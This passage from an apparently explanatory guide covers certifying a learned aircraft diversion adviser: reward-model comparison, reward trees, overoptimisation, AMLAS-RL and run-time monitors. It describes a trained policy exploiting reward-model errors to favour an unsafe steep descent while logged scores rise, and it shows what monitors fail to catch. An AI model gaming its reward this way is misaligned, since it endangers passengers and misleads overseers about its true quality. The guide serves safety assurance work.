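In 2021, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first puts both reward functions into a standard form that cancels potential shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores over a chosen set of cases:

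distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the functions differ only in zero point, positive scale and shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Version 1 scores each option once, so subtracting each flight's average score before calculating ρ is a simple equivalent. The table compares four models with model 1 on a single flight.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
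| Airport A | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Airport B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Airport C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance from model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Models 3 and 4 are equally far from model 1, but model 3 still puts airport A first and model 4 does not. The distance also depends on the cases chosen. The distance between the runway model and the hospital model from the specification would be 0 on any set of flights where long runways and hospitals always occur together. Shang and colleagues add that such measures ignore how a score affects training, so a small distance does not guarantee a similar policy.

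An applicant can use the distance to detect changes between releases or to check whether two groups of pilots produce similar models, but not to show that a model is correct, because that would require comparing it with the correct reward function.

### Reading the reward

Expert review is the remaining check, and it requires a reward model that an expert can read. Bewley and colleagues tried to build one for aircraft handling in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023). They replaced the neural network with a reward tree, in which yes-or-no questions such as "is the altitude below 50?" lead to a small number of end points, called leaves, each with one reward.

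The experiments used a simulated fast jet. Its three tasks were turning to follow another aircraft on a straight path, chasing one that manoeuvres at random, and approaching a runway. Each task lasted at most 20 to 25 seconds. The model received 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle.

The preferences came from a program, not from pilots. For each task, the researchers wrote a formula for good flying, and the program chose whichever of two flights scored better. The researchers could then measure how well the learned reward recovered the formula. Each run used 1,000 preferences over 200 flights, with ten runs for each combination of task and model type.

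The method first uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each whole flight a score. A leaf's reward is the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. The method keeps adding the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, then removes rules that contribute little. The final trees had about 20 leaves.

To test the rewards, the researchers had a simulated pilot fly using each one and scored its flights with the original formula. In the table, 0 means the pilot flew as well as it did when using the formula directly, 1 means it flew no better than at random, and a negative number means it flew better than with the formula. The figures are medians over ten runs.

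| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Tree built by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Using trees instead of networks reduced performance somewhat, but not by much on the two harder tasks. Neither type of model performed much worse when trained on a quarter of the data, or when up to about 20% of the preferences were wrong. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the networks but led to slightly worse flying, another case in which accuracy did not predict results.

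The researchers then read the best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. It contained the most important safety rule, a heavy penalty below an altitude of 50. The simulated pilot broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. The formula also rewarded staying at a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3. The tree also used some features that the formula did not. One leaf had a high reward because of a single moment in one good flight, when the other aircraft was far away.

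They could also trace a reward back to its evidence. To explain the low reward below 50, they found 49 preferences between flights that had entered that region and flights that had passed through the neighbouring one. In all 49, the program had preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-reward region. An auditor cannot do this with the adviser's neural network.

A single rule in such a tree can therefore be reviewed much like a requirement. A pilot can dispute a threshold of 43.3, and an engineer can look up the comparisons it was derived from. A tree with 20 leaves has only 190 pairs to compare, so an engineer could also check requirement 3 by hand.

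Reviewing the tree as a whole is harder. The researchers noticed that the distance of 20 was missing because they had written the formula themselves. Reviewers of real pilots' preferences would have no formula to compare the tree against, and a missing rule is much harder to notice than a strange one. Eight breaches in 500 flights is far too many for a safety limit, which is another reason to keep such limits in ordinary code.

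One disadvantage of a tree for the adviser is that 20 leaves allow at most 20 different scores if it scores each airport once. Many airports would therefore tie, and a small change in the wind could move one across a threshold. The applicant could train a tree and a network on the same comparisons and test both on the second group of pilots. The tree is easier to defend if the network predicts their choices only slightly better. If the network predicts them much better, reviewers can examine the flights on which the two disagree to find out what the network has learned that the tree has not.

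## Verify a policy trained on the reward model

In Version 1 of the diversion adviser, the reward model ranks standard plans from the flight computer, and pilots can judge plans of the same kind when the applicant collects comparisons. In Version 2, the policy writes its own plans, and training can lead it to plans that no pilot has judged. The reward model may give these plans high scores by mistake. Improving the reward model makes such mistakes rarer, but training still tends to steer the policy toward those that remain.

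### How training finds a bad plan

Suppose that in every plan the pilots compared, the aircraft began its descent between 100 and 130 nautical miles from the airport. Within that range, pilots slightly preferred to start later, because staying high saves fuel. The reward model learned to add 0.02 points to a plan's score for each mile of delay, and it had no comparisons from which to learn to stop at 100 miles. It therefore gives a descent from 50 miles a score 1 point higher than a descent from 100 miles. Pilots would reject such a steep descent, especially with a heart patient aboard. Assume their real preferences would score it 3 points lower than the descent from 100 miles.

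The starting policy imitates pilots and dispatchers, so it proposes the steep descent only once in 10,000 plans. With a penalty strength of τ = 1, the ideal trained policy would propose it about once in 3,700 plans. With τ = 0.1, it would propose it in 69% of plans. The training log would then show the average score from the reward model rising by 0.69, but not that the plans had become worse by about 2.1 on the pilots' own scale.

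If the 2,000 test comparisons contain no steep descents, the reward model's accuracy on them is the same whether or not the model overrates steep descents.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Testing every policy on people would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second, "proxy" reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised policies for the proxy's score, and used the gold model to measure how good the outputs really were.

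The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows the formula

gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. By calculus, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It has vanished by the time d is about 2.7 times as large, which corresponds to 7.4 times the divergence. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

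| Divergence from the starting policy | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 0.00 |
| 64 | −0.32 |

A policy reaches a divergence of 7.4 if it always proposes a plan that the starting policy would have proposed about one time in 1,600. Version 1 cannot diverge that far because it picks one plan from a list of eight, and its divergence from choosing at random is at most log 8, or 2.1.

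With these constants, stopping training early, at a divergence of 4, keeps 96% of the largest possible gain, while continuing to 64 leaves the policy worse than it was before training. An applicant who does not know where the peak is should therefore prefer to stop too early rather than too late.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy let the policy earn a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. An authority should therefore treat τ as a setting that affects how far the policy moves, and not credit it as a safeguard.

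These experiments date from 2022 and measured quality with another model, so their constants cannot be transferred to diversion plans. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits policies trained directly on comparisons, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. An applicant who switches to direct preference optimisation therefore still faces overoptimisation, even without a separate reward model.

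That work also tried to correct a known tendency to favour longer answers. The correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. By analogy, fixing the score for late descents might only shift the adviser's policy towards another scoring error, such as an overrated route or altitude.

The 2026 results from Shang and colleagues and from *R-Align* give little reason to think that better benchmark scores have solved this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. The applicant therefore has no formula for how many more pilots it would need to move the peak to a safe distance.

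### When a low error is enough

Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a reward model with low average error can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best available one, measured by the true reward. They also proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every option. How low the error must be depends on how thinly the data cover the rarest options. High regret remains possible even when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy.

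A single flight is enough to see why. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the data, and let m be the share of the data taken up by the rarest kind of plan. The error on that kind of plan can be at most ε/m, because anything larger would push the average above ε by itself. A policy that picks the highest score may choose a plan overrated by that amount over one underrated by the same amount. Hence

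regret ≤ 2ε/m

Suppose the data had included the steep descent once in 10,000 plans, and the reward model, which scores it 4 too high, scored every other plan perfectly. Its average error would be only 0.0004, but a policy that always chose the steep descent would have a regret of 3. To guarantee a regret below 0.5, the applicant would need an average error below 0.000025. The applicant can't demonstrate an error that small with 20,000 comparisons from pilots who sometimes press the wrong button.

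Increasing m is easier. The applicant can forbid descents that start outside the range of 100 to 130 miles, and similarly restrict other features that hardly vary in the comparisons. If the rarest kind of plan still allowed makes up one in 100 of the data, the average error can be as high as 0.0025, a limit that is still demanding but a hundred times looser. The applicant gives up some unusual plans that might have been good, though it had no evidence that they were.

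Pilots can also judge the policy's own plans. After training with τ = 0.1, most of them contain a steep descent, so even a small batch of new comparisons would expose it. The developers add the comparisons to the training data, retrain the reward model and then the policy, and check the new plans. Each round covers plans that the last policy favoured, but the next policy may favour others, so the developers need to repeat the process until new pilots stop finding serious faults.

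### The reward, the simulator and the emergencies

EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, does not include the objectives for reinforcement learning, which are in the draft. Until EASA finalizes the text, the applicant will need to agree with the authority on the evidence for each project.

In its September conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for. The paper also states that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. In Version 2, that process includes the reward model, the simulator and the simulated emergencies, so the applicant should also expect questions about each of these.

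An engineer can at least read a hand-written reward. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trains agents on a weighted sum of terms for staying near the route, keeping aircraft apart and not issuing commands too often, with a bonus for success at the end. Together, these terms led the agents to avoid small corrections and give instructions in clusters when an aircraft needed a larger manoeuvre. The researchers welcomed this because it matched how controllers work. But the clusters came from the combination of terms, so the policy can still surprise a reviewer who approves each term separately. With a learned reward, the reviewer usually has no separate terms to approve.

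Errors in the simulator can distort the policy much as errors in the reward model can. Suppose the simulator underestimates fuel use at low altitude by 5%. The policy will then favour low routes because their predicted fuel use is too low, and a test in the same simulator will show that the fuel is sufficient. The applicant should therefore recalculate fuel and flying time for each tested plan with a separate, established program, such as the one in the existing flight computer.

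A policy may also depend heavily on the range of situations it was trained in. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts a system-level hazard analysis method for reinforcement learning. Its example agent was judged safe only in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The agent did not always keep the required distance from obstacles, so the researchers added a penalty to the reward.

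An applicant who makes such a change has to verify the new policy, because the penalty can alter plans unrelated to the original fault. The penalty also doesn't guarantee the distance, since the agent can still accept it in exchange for reward elsewhere. This is another reason to enforce the adviser's legal fuel reserve with ordinary code.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It has six stages, from defining the component's safety requirements to testing it in the complete system, and each stage produces part of the argument. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, so it would suit the adviser's reward model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*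 (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adaptation for the policy, called AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | What AMLAS-RL produces | Example for Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | No more than one seriously wrong plan in 100 diversions |
| 2. Requirements | A form that engineers can build and test | Limits on fuel, runway length and descent |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and plans for training, internal testing and verification | Simulator, range of emergencies and starting policy |
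| 4. Learning | The trained policy and a log of design choices | Reward model, comparisons and τ |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Hidden emergencies and new pilots |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of wrong behaviour | Trials in a complete cockpit simulator |

Stage 3 differs most from the original. A supervised project can prepare its data sets before training, but in reinforcement learning the policy's own actions help determine what data it receives. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the data sets with the three plans. They apply AMLAS's criteria for good data to the simulator, which must reproduce real behaviour accurately, cover the operating environment and supply the same kind of inputs as the real system. The training plan must also make the policy explore widely enough.

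The independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they build the system. This prevents them from tuning the policy to the test, even by accident. Imrie and colleagues also advise developers to assume the reward gives minimal information about the policy's overall behaviour. Developers can use it to check whether training is making progress, but not whether the vehicle is safe.

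### The wheeled vehicle

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in zones that could damage its cargo. The vehicle takes 48 range-sensor readings as input and sets the speed of its left and right wheels. Its reward increases as it gets closer to the goal, with a deduction of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

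The developers planned 500 training episodes with everything in random positions, then tested the policy in 1,000 random trials. The policy passed, so they handed it to the verification team. That team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's journeys, and a model-checking program used that model to calculate the chance of each outcome.

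| | Requirement | Developers' test | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

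The policy passed every general test but failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to stage 3 and reconsider its plans. A similar check of the adviser would start many tests with fuel just above the legal reserve, or with one engine out and the nearest airport about to close.

An aviation authority would want stronger evidence than the example provides. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on the developers' 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. The 57.6% has a margin of about six points, so it does not firmly show a failure either. The unsafe-zone requirement applies to each mission, but the team compared it with an average. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16, which is within the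 limit, even though half the missions exceeded it.

The formulas for the model checker also use inconsistent codes. One formula codes a collision as 2 and a successful arrival as 3, while the next swaps them. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60% of the time. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a printing error. But a model checker checks whatever property it is given, so someone has to validate that property as carefully as any other requirement.

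### Testing the policy without its reward model

For Version 2, the applicant should first decide how the aircraft will turn the policy's probabilities into a plan. If the software draws a plan at random, the same emergency can produce different advice on different days. Showing the most probable plan makes the advice repeatable and removes many rare, odd plans. No crew would then see the steep descent with τ = 1, because it is rare, but every crew would see it with τ = 0.1, because it becomes the most probable plan.

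The applicant then has to rewrite the reward model's requirements, because the policy produces plans rather than scores.

| Requirement for the reward model | Requirement for the policy |
|---|---|
| Exclude plans below the legal fuel reserve before scoring | Every displayed plan meets the reserve when a separate program recalculates it |
| More crosswind never raises a score | More crosswind at an airport never makes the policy switch to that airport |
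| An airline base has almost no effect in a medical diversion | Adding a base changes the chosen airport in no more than 1% of medical diversions |
| The model agrees with a clear majority of the panel | New pilots find the plan acceptable and compare it with a standard plan |

A program can check all but the last of these in 100,000 simulated emergencies, without the reward model or the pilots. It should also check limits, such as where the descent may begin, that Version 1 never needed because the flight computer wrote the plans.

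For the last requirement, the applicant recruits pilots who took no part in training. For each emergency, the pilots see two plans, one from the policy and one that Version 1 would have ranked first, without being told which is which. They choose the better plan and also say whether either is unacceptable, because the better plan may still be a bad one.

If five pilots judge the plan for each of 300 randomly chosen emergencies, the applicant needs 1,500 judgments, or about 38 from each of 40 pilots. If they find no unacceptable plans, the result would support the limit of one in 100, provided the pilots' majority verdicts are right.

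The applicant should use a separate set of tests to search for failures. It can compare each plan's probability before and after training and send pilots the plans whose probability rose most. Pilots would see the steep descent first, because its probability rose from 0.01% to 69%. The applicant should exclude these results from the estimated failure rate, because it chose the plans for being suspicious.

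Judgments used to choose or improve a policy should not also serve as its final test. Suppose the developers save copies of the policy at several distances from its starting point and ask pilots which copy writes the best plans. This is a sensible way to find the peak, but the final test then needs other pilots and other emergencies. If the policy fails that test and the developers use the results to improve it, the next version needs a new test too. The applicant should plan for several groups of pilots and sets of emergencies, because an authority would have good reason to reject a final result from the same 300 emergencies used in three earlier attempts.

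The FAA has no standard procedure yet for verifying a policy trained on a reward model. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of an FAA research project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluated existing verification and validation methods and newer assurance techniques. It also assessed ways to reduce risk in operation, including contingency management and run-time assurance, which monitors a component in use. The report recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. An applicant can cite it in support of an agreement on a method for one project, but not as an approved method.

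### Whether the reward model still matters

An applicant could argue that the reward model's quality is irrelevant to approval because crews use the policy and never see the reward model's scores. If a poor reward model produces a poor policy, the policy will fail its tests, and if the policy passes, the training has done no harm. Authorities accept this reasoning for compilers, so fully verifying the policy might spare the applicant from qualifying the reward model as a tool.

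The argument works well for written requirements. Once a separate program has confirmed that a plan lands the aircraft with enough fuel, the weight the reward model gave fuel doesn't matter. The applicant could train the policy on a deliberately crude reward and still gain approval if the plans were good. Judging the policy directly also avoids relying on the reward model's test accuracy, which is a weak predictor of how the trained policy behaves.

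But the tests cover only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that earns a high reward by always driving in reverse. It could meet all three requirements, because none of them mentions direction, and still endanger a load that is secure only when the vehicle moves forwards. The adviser's steep descent would pass every check on fuel, runways and crosswind if the specification did not mention descents. A compiler's developers can test against a definition of the programming language, but the adviser's applicant turned to pilots' judgments because it could not write a full definition.

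Passing every written test therefore does not show that the defined behaviour matches the desired behaviour. Paul and colleagues had to argue for that match under Overarching Properties.

New pilots can find faults that nobody wrote down, but mainly common ones. If the policy proposed a steep descent on most flights, they would notice almost at once. But if it proposed one only at night with one engine out, which happens in one diversion in 500, a random sample of 300 emergencies would contain no such case about 55% of the time. A rate of one in 500 is within the limit of one in 100 but far above the stricter limit of one in 100,000, which no panel of pilots could check.

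The faults that both kinds of test miss are rare ones that no requirement covers. Evidence about the reward model is most useful for finding these faults, because it shows where they are likely. If the comparisons contain few night flights with an engine out, the verification team knows to test more such flights. If the reward model keeps giving higher scores as descents get steeper, pilots and engineers can decide where the limit should be, write it into the specification and check it on all 100,000 plans.

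An authority could therefore waive tool qualification for the reward model if it accepts that the policy's written requirements are complete enough and that the applicant has tested each one independently. It should still ask to see the comparisons, the reward model's known errors and the plans that training favoured most. If the applicant refuses to share these because the policy has already passed its tests, the authority has no good way to judge whether the tests covered the right cases.

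## Limit how much the system relies on the component

If the evidence about a learned component is too weak for its DAL, the applicant can collect more evidence or change the rest of the system so that safety depends less on the component. The second option usually means adding simpler software that can overrule the component, or relying on the crew to notice its mistakes.

### A monitor and a fallback

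In run-time assurance, conventionally certified software monitors an untrusted component during operation and takes over when necessary. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system on the F-16 fighter in which the untrusted component is the pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes control, flies clear of the terrain and hands control back to the pilot.

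ASTM, a standards organisation, numbers this practice F3269. It surrounds the untrusted component with four trusted parts:

- **Input manager:** rejects invalid data and checks measurements against one another.
- **Safety monitor:** watches the component's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- **Switch:** passes on one output at a time, from the source the monitor selects.
- **Recovery function:** provides a simple fallback that keeps the system safe.

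The designer sets a limit that the system must never cross and a stricter threshold at which the fallback takes over. Suppose the legal fuel reserve for the diversion adviser's aircraft is 1,200 kg. The monitor might reject any plan predicted to land with less than 1,400 kg, because a stronger headwind than expected could use up the extra 200 kg. A higher threshold would protect the reserve better but reject more good plans, so ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

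This protection works only where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. ASTM calls the situations where both are possible the system's coverage, and requires designers to keep the system operating within it. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) explains that designers must close any gap in coverage with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there.

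ASTM wrote the practice for unmanned aircraft, although it may apply to aspects of crewed ones. An applicant seeking to certify the adviser would therefore need the authority's agreement to use it. ASTM also warns designers not to substitute run-time assurance for good design of the untrusted component.

### How far independence can lower the level

A monitor may let the applicant develop the reward model to a lower DAL. Under ARP4754A, the previous edition of ARP4754B, one or both of two independent parts can have a lower level than the failure condition would otherwise require, if the condition occurs only when both parts go wrong. For a catastrophic failure condition, one part can be at DAL A and the other no lower than C, or both can be at B. For a major one, one part can be at C and the other at D, or both can be at D. AFuzion lists changes to level assignment among the revisions in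 ARP4754B, so the applicant should check these options against the current text.

The natural choice for the adviser is a monitor at DAL C and a reward model at DAL D. Nagarajan and colleagues also require the monitor, switch and fallback to meet the DAL of the function they protect.

The parts must be independent in practice. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from the nuclear industry, where the main worry was software faults shared by identical copies and the usual defence was to use different designs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists a runway sign classifier, which used two dissimilar neural networks, among the learned systems shown to be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C. Two reward models trained on different pilots' preferences would be a weaker safeguard, because the pilots may share a bias.

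The reduction also depends on whether the reward model can cause the failure condition by itself. If it ranks an airport with a closed runway first, the crew will see that ranking only if the monitor also fails. But a working monitor will let through a ranking that puts a legal but poor airport first, and the reward model's error is then enough to cause the failure condition. The reward model therefore has to stay at DAL C unless such a ranking has no more than a minor effect.

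Because EASA allows no reduction of level inside a machine learning constituent, the monitor must sit outside it.

### EASA's safety risk mitigation

Concept Paper Issue 2 calls this extra layer of protection "safety risk mitigation". Once the applicant has planned the rest of its work, EASA asks whether learning assurance and explainability leave too much risk. If they do, the applicant can monitor the constituent's output and switch to a traditional backup, or let the crew turn the function off. The need for mitigation is greater for more critical functions and higher AI levels.

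EASA does not let this layer make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics work. A monitor could help an applicant who cannot prove a useful limit on the network's error rate, but not one who has never decided whether sending a heart patient to a distant airport counts as a failure, because that decision belongs in the safety assessment.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes another possible route in Proposed Issue 03. An AI system shown to make operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one, with exceptions and a minimum level. The adviser's applicant would have to show that crews make better diversions with the adviser than without it.

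### A monitor for the diversion adviser

The monitor described below runs at DAL C, outside the constituent, and the figures given for it are assumptions. Version 1 can apply the airport checks before scoring, but in Version 2 the monitor has to check the plan after the policy generates it.

| Check | Source of information | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The flight is inside the ODD, with a weather report no more than 90 minutes old | Aircraft data and the crew's stated reason for diverting | Show the fallback list |
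| The runway is long enough, including the 15% margin | Runway database and landing calculation | Remove the airport |
| The aircraft lands with at least 1,400 kg of fuel | Existing flight computer | Remove the airport or plan |
| The airport is open on arrival | Current notices to pilots | Remove the airport |
| The crosswind is no more than 35 knots | Weather report | Remove the airport |
| Version 2's descent starts 100 to 130 miles out | The policy's plan | Substitute a standard plan |
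| No airport ranks above one that is better on every listed factor | All of the above | Show the fallback list |

The monitor checks both inputs and outputs because neither is enough alone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that different research communities have developed monitors that each address only part of the risk. EASA considers the edges of an ODD relatively simple to monitor when the inputs are a small table of values, like the adviser's, but much harder when they are images, like a camera system's.

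The fallback lists the remaining airports in order of flying time and alerts the crew that the learned ranking is switched off. Pilots know this order well, since US rules require the crew of a twin-engined airliner that loses an engine to land at the suitable airport they can reach soonest. But that airport may be a poor choice for a passenger having a heart attack. The F-16's autopilot can nearly always make the aircraft safer by climbing, but diversions have no equally safe default, so the applicant has to assess the fallback list for hazards too.

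If no airport passes, the screen should show the rejected ones with the reasons, because a crew with a fire on board may reasonably accept a short runway.

Only the last check in the table tests the order of the airports, and it rarely applies because one airport must be better than the other on every factor. Otherwise, choosing either airport means giving something up. If two airports differ on four factors, and each is equally likely to be better on any one of them, the chance that one is better on all four is 1 in 8. With ten factors, it falls to 1 in 512.

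### What the monitor lets through

Suppose a passenger is having a heart attack at night and two airports pass every check. One has calm, clear weather, but the nearest cardiac unit is two hours away by road. The other has a 25-knot crosswind and a cardiac unit ten minutes away. If the reward model ranks the calm airport first, the monitor displays that ranking because both runways are open and long enough, both winds are within limits and the aircraft has enough fuel to reach either one.

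A monitor can enforce only what someone was able to specify, so it removes the specified hazards and leaves the learned trade-offs unprotected.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may behave unexpectedly if the architecture prevents that behavior from affecting safety. This is convincing for a flight controller, because engineers can define dangerous speeds and altitudes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats run-time assurance as a way to limit a learned controller's authority without making the controller fully verifiable. The adviser's authority is already limited to ranking airports, but ranking them badly can still do harm.

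A more capable monitor might catch more poor rankings. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the limited performance of verifiable monitors is a major bottleneck. The paper lets monitors use the learned component's output, which designers usually prohibit, and derives conditions under which this stays safe. But the proof needs a definition of "safe". If the adviser's monitor used the reward model's scores to decide whether a ranking was poor, it would approve the reward model's mistakes.

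The applicant can instead turn part of the trade-off into a rule, which leaves less of it to the reward model. For example, doctors might agree that the top airport must not delay a heart patient's treatment by more than 15 minutes compared with the fastest option. The monitor could then reject the calm airport.

### The crew as a safeguard

ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, conventional software backs up a learning autopilot, and the pilot backs up both. The applicant seeking to certify the adviser will likewise want credit for crews rejecting bad rankings.

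Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, suggests caution. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid did not flag, and some followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, but related experiments found similar errors among professional pilots.

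Practice may help people learn when to trust a tool. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, describes controllers refining that skill through daily work, but it does not measure how often they rely on a tool too much. Airline pilots would use the adviser far less often. At one diversion per 1,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would need it about once every 17 months. In its September conference paper, EASA warns that operators may trust a system too little as well as too much. Telling crews to be sceptical could therefore make them ignore good advice.

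The applicant should also avoid counting the same protection twice. Suppose that out of 100 bad rankings, 70 break a written limit and 30 are legal but poor:

| | Break a written limit | Legal but poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rankings | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| The monitor blocks | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The crew would notice without a monitor | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Neither catches | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The monitor misses 30% of bad rankings and the crew miss 31%. About 24% get past both, rather than the 9% found by multiplying the two rates, because the crew mostly notice errors that the monitor already blocks. Crews may also share the raters' preferences. A pilot who likes landing at an airline base is unlikely to object when the adviser ranks one first.

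A simulator trial should give crews legal but poor rankings without warning them. If the reward model is seriously wrong in one diversion in 20, and crews may accept a seriously wrong ranking in at most one diversion in 100, they have to reject at least 80% of the bad rankings. Fourteen independent trials in which crews reject every bad ranking would support that figure with 95% confidence. If they accept one, the applicant would need 22 trials. A comparison group without the adviser would show whether its advice makes crews' choices worse.

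### When the remaining choices are minor

The applicant can find out how much depends on the reward model by assuming that it always picks the worst airport the monitor permits. If that choice would have at most a minor effect, the model needs only DAL D.

| Situation | Worst permitted choice | Possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| The destination runway is blocked and fuel is plentiful | A safe airport with a long bus journey afterwards | No safety effect |
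| The weather is worsening, but several good airports are close | A slightly farther airport that requires a routine change of plan | Minor |
| One engine has failed | An extra 35 minutes on the remaining engine | Major |
| A passenger is having a heart attack | An extra hour before treatment | Major, or hazardous if the authority counts the patient's death as an effect |

The applicant could restrict the reward model to the first two situations and use written rules for the others. At DAL D, Version 1 could then follow the route that Dmitriev and colleagues found through existing standards. That route assumes supervised learning, so Version 2 would still need a separate agreement. Starting this way also fits the FAA's plan to gain experience with lower-risk applications first.

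The drawback is that the adviser would be easiest to approve where crews need it least. A crew can manage without it when choosing between several good airports, but would value advice when a passenger is dying, and this version could not give it. The restricted adviser could still save some work and give the applicant operating experience, but good results on easy diversions would be little evidence of how well it would handle medical ones.

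### When permitted choices add up

The worst permitted choice can look minor in a single ranking but become dangerous when repeated. Suppose an aircraft burns 40 kg of fuel a minute, the adviser updates its ranking as the weather changes, and the crew follow it each time.

| Minutes since the diversion began | Fuel on board | Top airport | Flying time | Predicted fuel on landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
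| 0 | 6,000 kg | A | 50 minutes | 4,000 kg |
| 20 | 5,200 kg | B | 60 minutes | 2,800 kg |
| 50 | 4,000 kg | C | 65 minutes | 1,400 kg |

Every recommendation passes the monitor, and each new airport may score slightly higher than the last. But the crew could have landed after 50 minutes with 4,000 kg of fuel, and they now arrive at C after 115 minutes with 1,400 kg. If the runway there is blocked, they have five minutes before they start using the legal reserve.

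The applicant could forbid a change of airport unless the current one fails a check, much as the ACAS X designers prohibited repeated reversals. The monitor would then have to store earlier recommendations as well as check the current plan. This rule would prevent only the sequence of recommendations that someone had anticipated.

A choice that the monitor permits for each aircraft can also cause problems when many aircraft make it at once. If a storm closes a large airport, the advisers on twelve aircraft might all rank the same alternative first, even though it has room for only five more. Each aircraft's monitor would permit the diversion because that airport is open and within reach. The reward model's preference would be the same in every cockpit, so the crews' choices would not spread out as they might if each crew decided alone.

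EASA expects organisations to monitor in-service data for trends that might erode safety margins, and this monitoring could reveal such patterns after approval. But an applicant that wants DAL D has to justify the minor classification before approval. It should simulate whole diversions, with repeated updates and several aircraft at once, and grade the worst outcome of the sequence rather than the worst single ranking.

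## Assemble the evidence and pass the audit

The applicant now has a specification, comparisons from one group of pilots, test results from another, and a monitor. The authority has to decide whether this evidence is enough without reading all of it. Software auditors already handle this problem by reviewing the work several times during a project and checking samples.

### How authorities audit software

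The applicant first writes a plan for software aspects of certification. It describes the system, its DAL, the development and test methods, and any tools the applicant wants credit for. The authority comments on the plan before most of the work begins, so the applicant learns early if a method is unacceptable.

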